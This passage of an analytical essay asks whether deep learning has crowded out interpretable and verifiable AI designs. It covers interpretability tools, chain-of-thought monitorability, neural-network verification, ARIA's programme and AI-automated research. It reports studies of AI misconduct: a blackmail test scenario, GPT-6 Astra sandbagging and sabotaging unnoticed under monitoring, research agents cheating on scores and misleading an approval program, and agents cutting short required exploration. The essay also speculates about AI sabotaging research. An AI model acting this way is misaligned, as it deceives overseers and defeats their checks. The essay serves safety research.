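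Sparse models may need some of this extra computation because GPUs gain little from skipping scattered zeros, a disadvantage of the kind Hooker calls losing the hardware lottery. If computing power kept doubling every two years, that growth alone would make up a factor of 100 in about 13 years and a factor of 1,000 in about 20. But ordinary models would improve over that time too, and more computing power would not by itself keep large sparse models readable.

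*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the basic idea. It found that people could make sense of a substantial share of the non-zero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary networks, though again only in small models.

### Reading ordinary networks after training

Post-hoc interpretability, the rival route, tries to explain an ordinary network after training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that these methods look for structure that training never created. One of them, a probe, is a small classifier that tests whether information is present in the network's internal numbers, but finding it there does not prove that the network uses it. Another, the sparse autoencoder, breaks those numbers down into recurring patterns that people can label, but different training runs produce different sets of patterns. The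 paper cites a 2026 result in which random versions of this tool matched properly trained ones on some tests. Guide Labs sells inherently interpretable models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but anyone who relies on post-hoc tools still has to answer these objections.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculate how a small change in the model's internal state affects its chance of producing that word now or later. They average this effect over a thousand texts to separate words the model is generally disposed to use from words that one passage happens to call for. The lens gives a ranked list of words for a single moment in the model's processing, and many of those words never appear in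 the output.

The researchers then changed the internal state to see whether the words affected the model's answer. They asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and just before it answered, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby". In a larger set of trials, the replacement word was among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. A probe cannot provide this kind of evidence because it reads the network without changing it.

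In a safety test, the model played an office assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the same executive plans to shut it down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "fake" and "fictional". Under normal conditions, the model identified the scenario as a test in its reasoning in 71% of runs and attempted blackmail in none of 180. After the researchers removed the patterns for words like "fake", it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The tool had therefore exposed a tendency that the model's ordinary behaviour concealed.

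The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the patterns it can read account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal state. The researchers do not claim that all scheming would show up in these patterns, since a well-practised bad habit might bypass them. An alarming word is therefore useful evidence, but the absence of one is not good evidence that a model is safe. Rudin's objection applies here too, because a partial explanation still leaves people unsure about the case at hand.

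Anthropic built both the model and the tool, so outside checks matter. *J-Space*, an article on the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, makes a start with a small example on an openly available model.

### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Many recent models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading these steps is the easiest way to check a model, but they may not match the calculation that produced the answer. They have become less reliable in at least one leading model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection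 and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation, which calls the decrease "substantial".

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. It found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text. It also concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

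The design of the network may make this worse. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so it can compute more before producing any text. Several AI safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies could copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read any of the reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

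Losing readable reasoning is a more immediate lock-in risk than the neglect of decision trees. People already have readable reasoning, as a by-product of how earlier models worked. If a less readable design is cheaper to run, a company that keeps its models readable will have higher costs than competitors that switch. The Southern railways solved a similar problem by agreeing to change their gauge together.

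### Does checking need a different design?

A system is checkable if people can predict whether it will go wrong in cases they have not tried. A formal proof would be the strongest way to predict this, but people can also do it by understanding how the system works.

The three rules from Broward County pass easily because anyone can see what they would predict for any defendant. OpenAI's sparse transformer passes for brackets, where people used the circuit to predict a failure that had not yet been tested. Steerling-8B passes only for its last step. People have used Anthropic's lens to find concealed tendencies in a far more capable model, but it does not yet let them predict where that model will fail.

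Every design that does well on language comes from deep learning. Steerling-8B and the sparse transformers are neural networks trained by backpropagation on ordinary GPUs, with the same software and much the same data as their competitors. Rule lists and additive models have no known route to general language ability, so neglecting them has probably done little harm in this area. The choice is therefore mostly between kinds of neural network, and ideas transfer easily between them. Gao and colleagues, for instance, trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with links that translate between the two. By changing a readable unit in the sparse model, they could make the ordinary model close a quotation with the wrong mark.

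This makes it more likely that people will get checkable AI through deep learning than that they will need a design deep learning has shut out. It does not make success likely, because nobody has yet combined the readability of the small models with the ability of the large ones. Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, a capable model of any design might be just as hard to read, and people would lack checkable AI because the problem is hard, not because of lock-in.

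## Verifiable AI systems against deep learning

A mathematical proof covers every case in a stated range, including cases nobody has tested, so it would be a stronger check than reading a model's circuits or concepts. Researchers can already prove some properties of neural networks, but only for small networks or narrow claims. Some of them think people should build advanced AI around proofs from the start.

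### What a proof about an AI system covers

Such a proof needs three things, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) calls a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

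Suppose a chemical plant uses a tiny neural network to control a valve. The network reads a pressure x on a scale from 0 to 1, and the engineers want proof that it never opens the valve beyond 0.8. The network has two hidden units,

a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 0.5),

and its output is a − b. The simplest method works out the range of each unit and combines the worst cases. Over all readings, a can be as high as 1 and b as low as 0, so the output cannot exceed 1. That is true, but it doesn't prove the specification. The bound is loose because a reaches 1 only when x is 1, and b is then 0.5. Splitting the readings into shorter ranges tightens it.

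| Range of x | Range of a | Range of b | Highest possible a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 |

The three shorter ranges cover every reading, and the output stays below 0.8 in each, so the proof is complete. A better method tracks how both units depend on x. Above 0.5 the output is x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, so no splitting is necessary. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) explains that Gehr and colleagues did something similar in 2018 with geometric shapes called zonotopes.

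This proof covers infinitely many readings, which no amount of testing could do. But it assumes that the sensor is accurate and the valve moves as instructed. If the sensor sticks, or if the engineers should have chosen 0.4 as the limit, the tank can burst even though the network meets its specification.

### What verification tools can handle

Each hidden unit in the valve network is either off or passes its input on. A network with 300 such units could in principle have 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that the general verification problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Tools for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning they never certify a false claim but sometimes give no answer.

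Good tools rule out most combinations in large groups. A standard test asks 186 questions about 45 networks, each with 300 units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some questions took days and some runs never finished. In this year's International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of about two minutes each.

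*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered thirteen tools. Eight teams entered the previous year, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the two methods from the valve example and answered 94% of the 3,373 questions in the main track.

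| Network | Weights | Result for the winning tool |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples from 80 questions |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 each | 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples from 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 proofs from 200 |
| Classifier for small photographs | 3.6 million | 139 proofs and 38 counterexamples from 200 |
| VGG16 photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 proofs from 18 |

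VGG16 is by far the largest network, but each proof about it covers only one photograph and slight changes to it, in some cases to a single pixel. It is also an old network, and the test that uses it dates from 2022, so the largest network size in the competition has not grown for four years. The designers of the two transformers in the table cut them to two or three layers because attention is hard to bound, and these models label only about 60% of images correctly.

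Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or unsupported, including the winner, which gave one. Another entrant, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner, but that test is poor at catching false proofs because its designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. Many methods also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, so a network's real output can differ slightly from the one in the proof. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

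### What certification costs in accuracy

A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which a tool has proved that no small change to the pixels would alter the label. Colour values in these images run from 0 to 255, and the table gives how much each value may change. All these networks were trained with methods designed to make proofs easier. CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of object, and TinyImageNet has 200.

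| Test | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 8 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, wider network | 1 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The last column helps explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, which is 17.5 points in the first row. Even if every unfinished attempt had ended in a proof, certified accuracy would have reached only 72.6%. So for at least 11% of the images, a small change does fool the network, and a better verifier could not certify them. The wider network is more accurate, but its certified score is lower, probably because so many attempts ran out of time. With unlimited computing, it might have the higher certified score.

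Training for provability also lowers ordinary accuracy. Networks trained only for accuracy label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 85% for the provable network here. When the network is trained to withstand a pixel change of 8, which is still hard to see, accuracy falls below 60%.

### The distance to frontier models

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, almost 1,300 times as many as VGG16 and over two million times as many as either of the cut-down vision transformers. Leading companies no longer publish the sizes of their best models, but the Chinese company Moonshot released a model with about a trillion weights in 2025.

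The range of inputs a proof must cover may be a bigger problem than model size. Someone who relies on a chatbot wants a guarantee about everything it might read, and text has no simple variation, like a slight change in an image's brightness, that covers the interesting cases. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that if a verifier can only feed texts to a model and see its answers, in the worst case it has to try every text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 texts of just 20 tokens. The paper concludes that proofs are practical only for sets of texts that people can describe by a rule, such as a grammar.

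Existing proofs about language models are much narrower. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guaranteed bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. The bounds apply to parts of the model's calculation for inputs close to a given text, and they don't limit what the model will write.

The goal of one VNN-COMP test is to guarantee that a chatbot will recognise when someone asks whether it is a robot, or asks a medical question. A language model turns each sentence and its paraphrases into lists of numbers, and the researchers draw a box around them. A separate network of about 4,000 weights must classify every point in the box correctly. The best tools settled all 1,080 test cases, and in 61% of them they found a point that the network got wrong. Some of those points may not correspond to any sentence, some paraphrases will fall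 outside the box, and nobody verified the language model that produced the numbers.

### Designs that start from proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only way to guarantee safe and controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above human level. Their proposal avoids most of the difficulties above because it doesn't require anyone to verify the AI itself. They argue that an AI's calculations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so people could set formal limits on actions and allow only those that come with a proof of compliance. An AI that nobody understands could supply the proof, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

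Dalrymple and colleagues define a wider family of approaches they call guaranteed safe AI. They want developers of sufficiently capable or dangerous systems to have to show that the systems are safe, as builders of critical infrastructure already do. They also argue that guaranteed safe systems could remain competitive with AI that offers no guarantees.

A third idea is to train a neural network to do a task and then replace the network with a program. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool wrote Python code for the network's method. The researchers then translated the code into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers far from the training data. Tegmark called this a toy example. It works because a short program for addition exists,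 but nobody knows whether one exists for translating a contract.

Engineers can prove that a moving machine will settle down by finding a certificate, a function that always falls as time passes, like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. They then don't have to follow every path the machine could take. The drone controller in the competition has such a certificate, but its designers replaced the drone's physics with a small neural network that approximates it, so the 68 proofs apply to the approximation.

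In all of these proposals, neural networks find the action, the program or the certificate, and a small conventional program checks it. So none of them needs a technology that competes with deep learning the way helium-cooled reactors competed with light-water reactors.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research. Dalrymple designed the programme, which has run since mid-2024. The original plan was to build languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs, adapt leading AI models to use these tools, and then demonstrate, in fields such as energy networks and clinical trials, a "gatekeeper" AI that lets another system act only within proven limits.

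ARIA has since dropped much of this. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, explains why in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. General AI models advanced faster than expected, so ARIA put the £18 million meant for adapting them towards the software tools instead. It also came to doubt that governments would agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. ARIA adds on its *Safeguarded AI* page that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available.

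The programme now pays for tools that let many AI agents write verified software together, and for applying them, initially to cybersecurity. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists awards of £2.5–3.5 million for teams that build verified defences and £2–3 million for a team that attacks them. The work is due to end in late 2027. The choice of cybersecurity has a good precedent in an American military programme, cited by Ammann, in which formally verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter.

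This is a retreat from proving things about AI to using AI to prove things about software. It may well be the better use of £59 million, but if it succeeded, people would get secure software and learn little about how to guarantee the behaviour of the AI that wrote it.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Critics mostly accept that proofs work inside a formal model, but they doubt that anyone can write the model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. He thinks that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees about AI in the real world.

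In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds discusses proposals to prove that something is biologically harmless. He points out that people don't know what all human DNA does, or what about 40% of RNA is, and that the model would have to include quantum chemistry. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but thinks it is no substitute for other safety work. He says it would be uncompetitive if people tried to use it instead of generally capable AI.

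Human minds may be even harder to model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology, or model psychology well enough to prove that it doesn't. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), quoting the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, raises the older objection that a proof based on today's physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

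Proponents reply that a model of the world only has to include everything that could happen, and may also include things that could not. The simplest bound on the valve did this, since it allowed for an output of 1 that no reading produces, but it was too loose to prove anything useful. A model of society that allowed for every possible human reaction would probably be too loose as well, because some imaginable reaction would make almost any action look dangerous. Another commenter on the same post calls it "risible" to claim that such models can be both complete and informative.

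Martinez Suñe also objects that Dickson overstates what the approach claims. A specification can set a limit on the probability of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues don't promise a failure rate of zero in their paper. This answers the complaint about certainty but doesn't help much with biology, where the difficulty is calculating any trustworthy probability.

The objections are therefore strongest against the most ambitious proposals. They apply less to software security, because programmers can state precisely that a program must never reveal a password, and computers follow known rules. One reader who thinks most of the plan is unworkable still defends the part about software security.

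### Neglect, difficulty or lack of demand

Verified AI may be small-scale because deep learning has drawn away people and money, because the problem is hard, or because few customers want it. Only the first explanation would be lock-in, since a hard problem would be just as hard if another design had become dominant.

There is some evidence that verifiable AI has been neglected. The entire budget of the Safeguarded AI programme is around the top of the range that Hooker gave for the cost of designing a single AI chip. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an estimate that only one in a thousand AI researchers works on safety of any kind. In this year's competition, two people at Stony Brook University came second with a new verification tool that they had spent two months directing an AI coding assistant to write, which suggests that a small effort can still achieve a lot. However, the tool largely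 combined methods that others had published, so it is better evidence that good tools now take little effort to build than that researchers had overlooked good ideas.

The mechanisms behind lock-in are also weaker for verifiable AI than for most rivals of deep learning. The best verification tools run on GPUs, and several use the same software that people use to train neural networks. Better hardware for deep learning therefore speeds up proofs too. ARIA's decision not to adapt AI models is the clearest case of progress in deep learning diverting money from this work, but the models it would have adapted were neural networks.

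The evidence for difficulty is stronger. The number of possible texts doesn't depend on how many people study the problem. More computing wouldn't remove the images that really fool certified networks, although better training might produce networks with fewer of them. Proof effort for ordinary software has also grown quickly with program size, for reasons unrelated to deep learning. Above all, a general AI made entirely of readable rules would need the same specification of harm and the same model of the world as one built with deep learning. NP-hardness alone is weaker evidence, because it concerns the worst case, and the aircraft networks became easy to verify despite it.

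Demand for verification appears where an authority requires evidence. The aerospace company Collins contributed a VNN-COMP test on networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out, because manufacturers must satisfy aviation regulators before they can use machine learning in critical functions. Several tools solved all 62 of its problems. Where no authority requires evidence, a buyer has little reason to choose a classifier that is right 85% of the time, with a guarantee about tiny changes to pixels, over one that is right 95% of the time without it. Tegmark would create demand by law, banning AGI without quantitative safety limits much as governments ban untested medicines. ARIA judges that governments won't agree on gatekeepers soon, which suggests that this demand is a long way off.

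A large, well-funded programme to verify capable AI systems would help to separate these explanations. It should make quick progress if neglect is the main cause and stall if difficulty is. Nobody has run such a programme, and ARIA's results in 2027 will mostly concern software because it changed its plan.

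## Whether advanced AI would rebuild neglected designs

The pair at Stony Brook who directed an AI coding assistant built one of the best verification tools in two months. If AI keeps making code, proofs and experiments cheaper, a few enthusiasts could revive a neglected design that once needed a laboratory. AI could raise the yearly chance of success by simplifying the task and by supplying extra researchers. Both would be much faster forms of the general progress that Bostrom relies on.

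The same AI would also improve the dominant design, so cheaper research need not help its rivals catch up.

### A rewrite in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator wrote most of it in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so caused crashes and leaks. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs, but until recently a project of this size could not realistically change languages. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), calls the choice of language "a one-way decision".

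In May 2026 he moved all 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, using up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy wrote the new code and two others checked it for faults. The computing cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers who knew the code a year, with no other improvements in the meantime, and says "We never would've done that."

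Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has a stake in the story. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the Rust code in the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The rewrite fixed 128 old bugs and introduced 19 known new ones, all since fixed.

By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, Bun was right to stay with Zig until AI cut the cost of switching. If AI cuts that cost widely, many lock-ins that depend on old code will become much weaker.

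Bun was an easy case, though. The old program showed the agents what every part should do. Its tests, which make more than a million checks, were written in a third language and so worked on the new version too. Rust was also already popular and well documented. The rewrite resembles the Southern railways' change of gauge, when everybody knew that the new gauge worked. Agents building a design that has never worked would have no program to copy and no tests to pass.

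### Proofs by the hundred

Proofs have also become easier to produce, which matters for designs that depend on verification. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

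Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The others are less certain, and OpenAI accepts that some may contain errors. Nobody outside the company had verified the collection when it appeared. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release did not endorse the proofs. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that these mathematicians also asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

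Even with those reservations, the release suggests that finding proofs may soon stop being the main obstacle to verified software. It helps much less with verified AI, where the main difficulty is stating what to prove, whereas open problems in mathematics are already stated.

### Automated research with a score to improve

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents doing their own research. Each team of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce one kind of bad behaviour in a small open model, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU and saw its score on several public benchmarks. They could repeat this for up to 48 hours, but could not copy answers from a stronger model.

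The agents' best methods reduced all ten behaviours, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for reducing seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

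The comparison is biased towards the agents because they could revise their ideas after seeing results, while the people could not. Picking the best of about 150 scored methods also exaggerates how good that method is. The comparison is better evidence that agents can try many ideas cheaply than that they have better ideas.

A revived design could benefit from this sort of search, since much of what it lacks is the small adjustments its rival gained through years of practice. Agents could rediscover some of the lost tacit knowledge by trial and error, but they would need a score that improves steadily and trials short enough to repeat.

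### Agents that gave up early

Open questions have no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data doesn't match the model's assumptions. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented GPUs. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as conference reviewers and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

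The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Their first hypotheses were close to the original authors', but they rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets and reported the failures as findings. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

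One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no useful signal existed after trying a few signals from inside the model. An AI reviewer repeatedly pointed out many of the same faults, but the agents mostly added caveats to their papers instead of starting again.

Stopping after one weak trial would keep a neglected design neglected. An agent that did this would abandon good designs far more often than the careful chooser in the earlier example, and would leave behind reports that those designs do not work.

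The evidence comes from only two questions, and the reviewers, who had already answered those questions in their own way, knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They disagree among themselves about whether the cause is poor judgement, a lack of creativity or "epistemic lock-in". They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better. It could also be fairly easy to make agents more persistent by requiring a minimum number of well-powered trials before they may drop an idea. But when Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to spend a minimum time exploring, the agents found ways to finish sooner.

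### When AI improves the winner too

Mohamed Mabrok, of Qatar University, compares science to a walker who always goes downhill and so gets stuck in the nearest valley, even if a much deeper one lies beyond the next ridge. In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026), he warns that AI could deepen the valley science is already in. Using AI mainly to improve existing methods makes them more productive, so researchers give up more by leaving them. He thinks most current uses of AI in science are of this kind, though he gives no count.

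Arthur's payoffs show when this would happen. Suppose 90 people have adopted design A, which offers 10 + 0.1n, so it now stands at 19 points. Nobody has adopted design B, which offers 4 + 0.3n and stands at 4. Let one unit of learning be the experience that one adopter provides, and suppose that AI can now supply such units through automated research, without any buyers. If A gains k units for every unit B gains, then after B has gained m units the two are level when

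4 + 0.3m = 19 + 0.1km, or m = 15 ÷ (0.3 − 0.1k).

| Units A gains for each unit B gains | Units B needs to draw level | Total shortfall on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 383 points |
| 1 | 75 | 570 points |
| 2 | 150 | 1,133 points |
| 3 | Never | No limit |

The last column is the total of B's shortfalls against A at each step, which is roughly what somebody must pay to keep B going until it is competitive. At k = 3 the gap stays at 15 points forever, and above 3 it widens.

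Making all research ten times faster would leave k unchanged. If both designs learned equally, B would still need 75 units but would get them in a tenth of the time. A general speed-up therefore helps a rival only if it was already catching up. The effect on other rivals depends on which designs people use AI to develop, and at present they overwhelmingly choose the leader. At the five AI conferences described earlier, papers with "language model" as a keyword outnumbered those on state-space models by almost 90 to one in 2025.

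B would have no hope of catching up at that ratio if experience always improved a design at a steady rate, but it rarely does. On Wright's curve, each doubling of experience brings the same percentage saving, so A would need 90 more units to get the percentage saving that B could get from its second. A design can also reach a limit. If A could never offer more than 20 points, B would overtake it by its 54th unit, however fast A improved. Mabrok's argument is therefore strongest while the dominant design still has much room to improve, as deep learning seems to.

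### Does AI narrow what researchers study?

Data on the natural sciences seem at first to support Mabrok. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify 310,957 papers that used AI methods among 41.3 million published since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how wide an area samples of papers covered. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less area than samples of other papers, and the gap appeared in more than 70% of about 200 sub-fields.

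Scientists have strong reasons to use AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations, although some of that difference may reflect which scientists choose to use AI.

The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, not a measure of how much science has narrowed over time. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they could be narrower as a group and still add subjects to science as a whole. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics, and most of the AI papers they studied used methods older than today's language models.

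The study found that the amount of available data predicted where scientists adopted AI, while a subject's popularity, earlier impact and funding hardly did. Neglected designs have little data because few people have built or measured them. If AI helps most where data are plentiful, it will raise k without anybody intending to favour the incumbent.

AI can also fill gaps in the data on neglected subjects. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. After scientists suddenly gained hundreds of thousands of its predictions in July 2021, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with a known structure. Drug developers have not followed so far. AI may draw researchers towards subjects with plenty of data when they need that data to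 use it, but spread them out when it supplies the missing data. Good simulations might supply the missing data for a neglected reactor or chip, provided that somebody has measured enough to make the simulations trustworthy.

The automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' experiment are a more direct test, because the agents chose what to try. They converged on whatever the literature favoured. When they worked on a model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes, 98% of their methods retrained the model on its own improved answers, an approach that builds on a well-known 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. On two other behaviours, the agents changed methods when another one scored better, so they were not simply following habit.

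The convergence was also easy to break. In two further runs, agents could proceed only with methods that another model judged novel enough. Novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 on one behaviour and from 42 to 66 on the other, while the human researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41. The novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on agreeing with mistakes. Agents will apparently explore unusual ideas if told to, so the diversity of automated research is largely up to whoever runs it.

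### Who would pay for the rebuild?

Anthropic paid to rewrite Bun because its own product relied on Bun and would crash less often after the rewrite. A company that developed an inherently interpretable or verifiable rival to its own models would bear the whole cost of work that benefits everybody. If cheaper research made this work as cheap as the Bun rewrite, a charity could afford to fund it.

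But AI mainly cuts the cost of labour. OpenAI's sparse transformers would still need far more computing than ordinary ones, because better code would close only part of the gap. If AI agents can produce far more ideas, those ideas will compete for the same GPUs, and the companies that own the GPUs will decide which ones to try. Those companies earn their money from the dominant design. Public funders are less tied to it, but even ARIA dropped its plan to adapt leading models for verification.

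AI may also reduce demand for neglected designs by repairing the dominant one. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, the agents found roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's safety score to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. A developer who can repair known faults this quickly has little commercial reason to start again with a different design. But the score covers only ten behaviours that people already know how to test, and the main attraction of a checkable design is that it could reveal behaviours they don't yet know how to test.

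### Would an AI favour its own design?

None of these experiments asked agents to choose between deep learning and an alternative, so there is no direct evidence. The most likely source of bias is training. A language model learns from a literature in which neural networks outperform other methods, and its familiarity with PyTorch and transformers makes them the easiest tools for it to use.

Mabrok hopes that AI will help science out of its valley, so he considers this objection at length. He replies that the training text also includes abandoned ideas. The engineer Haithem Taha, for instance, built a new theory of how wings produce lift from a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics that the pioneers of flight had never applied to it, but only after years of studying the history of the subject. An AI could search for such unused combinations far more widely than one person. Mabrok adds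 that an AI has no career to protect and has not spent years training in one method that it would be reluctant to abandon.

That argument is right about careers but less convincing about method, since the agents that converged on one popular technique had no careers either. Mabrok's proposals, such as tools that match forgotten methods to current problems, make more sense as things people would have to ask AI to do than as things it will do unprompted.

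More troubling, an AI might deliberately steer research away from a system meant to replace or constrain it. None of these studies shows this happening. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, including eight in which an agent tried to mislead the program that approved its plans, but the agents were trying to get a better score. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Still, deliberate sabotage would be especially hard to notice in research on a neglected design, because people already expect the design to fail.

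### Before or after entrenchment

Waiting for better AI can shorten the time needed to revive a neglected design. In the worked example, B needs 50 units to match an incumbent that stands still with 90 adopters. If people wait until A has 900 adopters, A offers 100 points and B needs 320 units. But if AI has by then made learning ten times faster, those 320 units take only as long as 32 would have taken before, so the revival, once begun, takes less time than it would have without the delay. This favors the completion conjecture, which sets no deadline.

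People who want checkable AI do have a deadline, because they want to be able to check a system before they hand it a power grid. A design that arrived ten years later would have to displace a system that other equipment, contracts and laws already depend on. Bun suggests that AI will make the software part of such a switch easier, but it gives no reason to think that laws and contracts will change any faster. Chen and colleagues also worry that automation may help safety research less than capability research, because capability research gives quicker feedback. In the worked example, that would mean a higher k.

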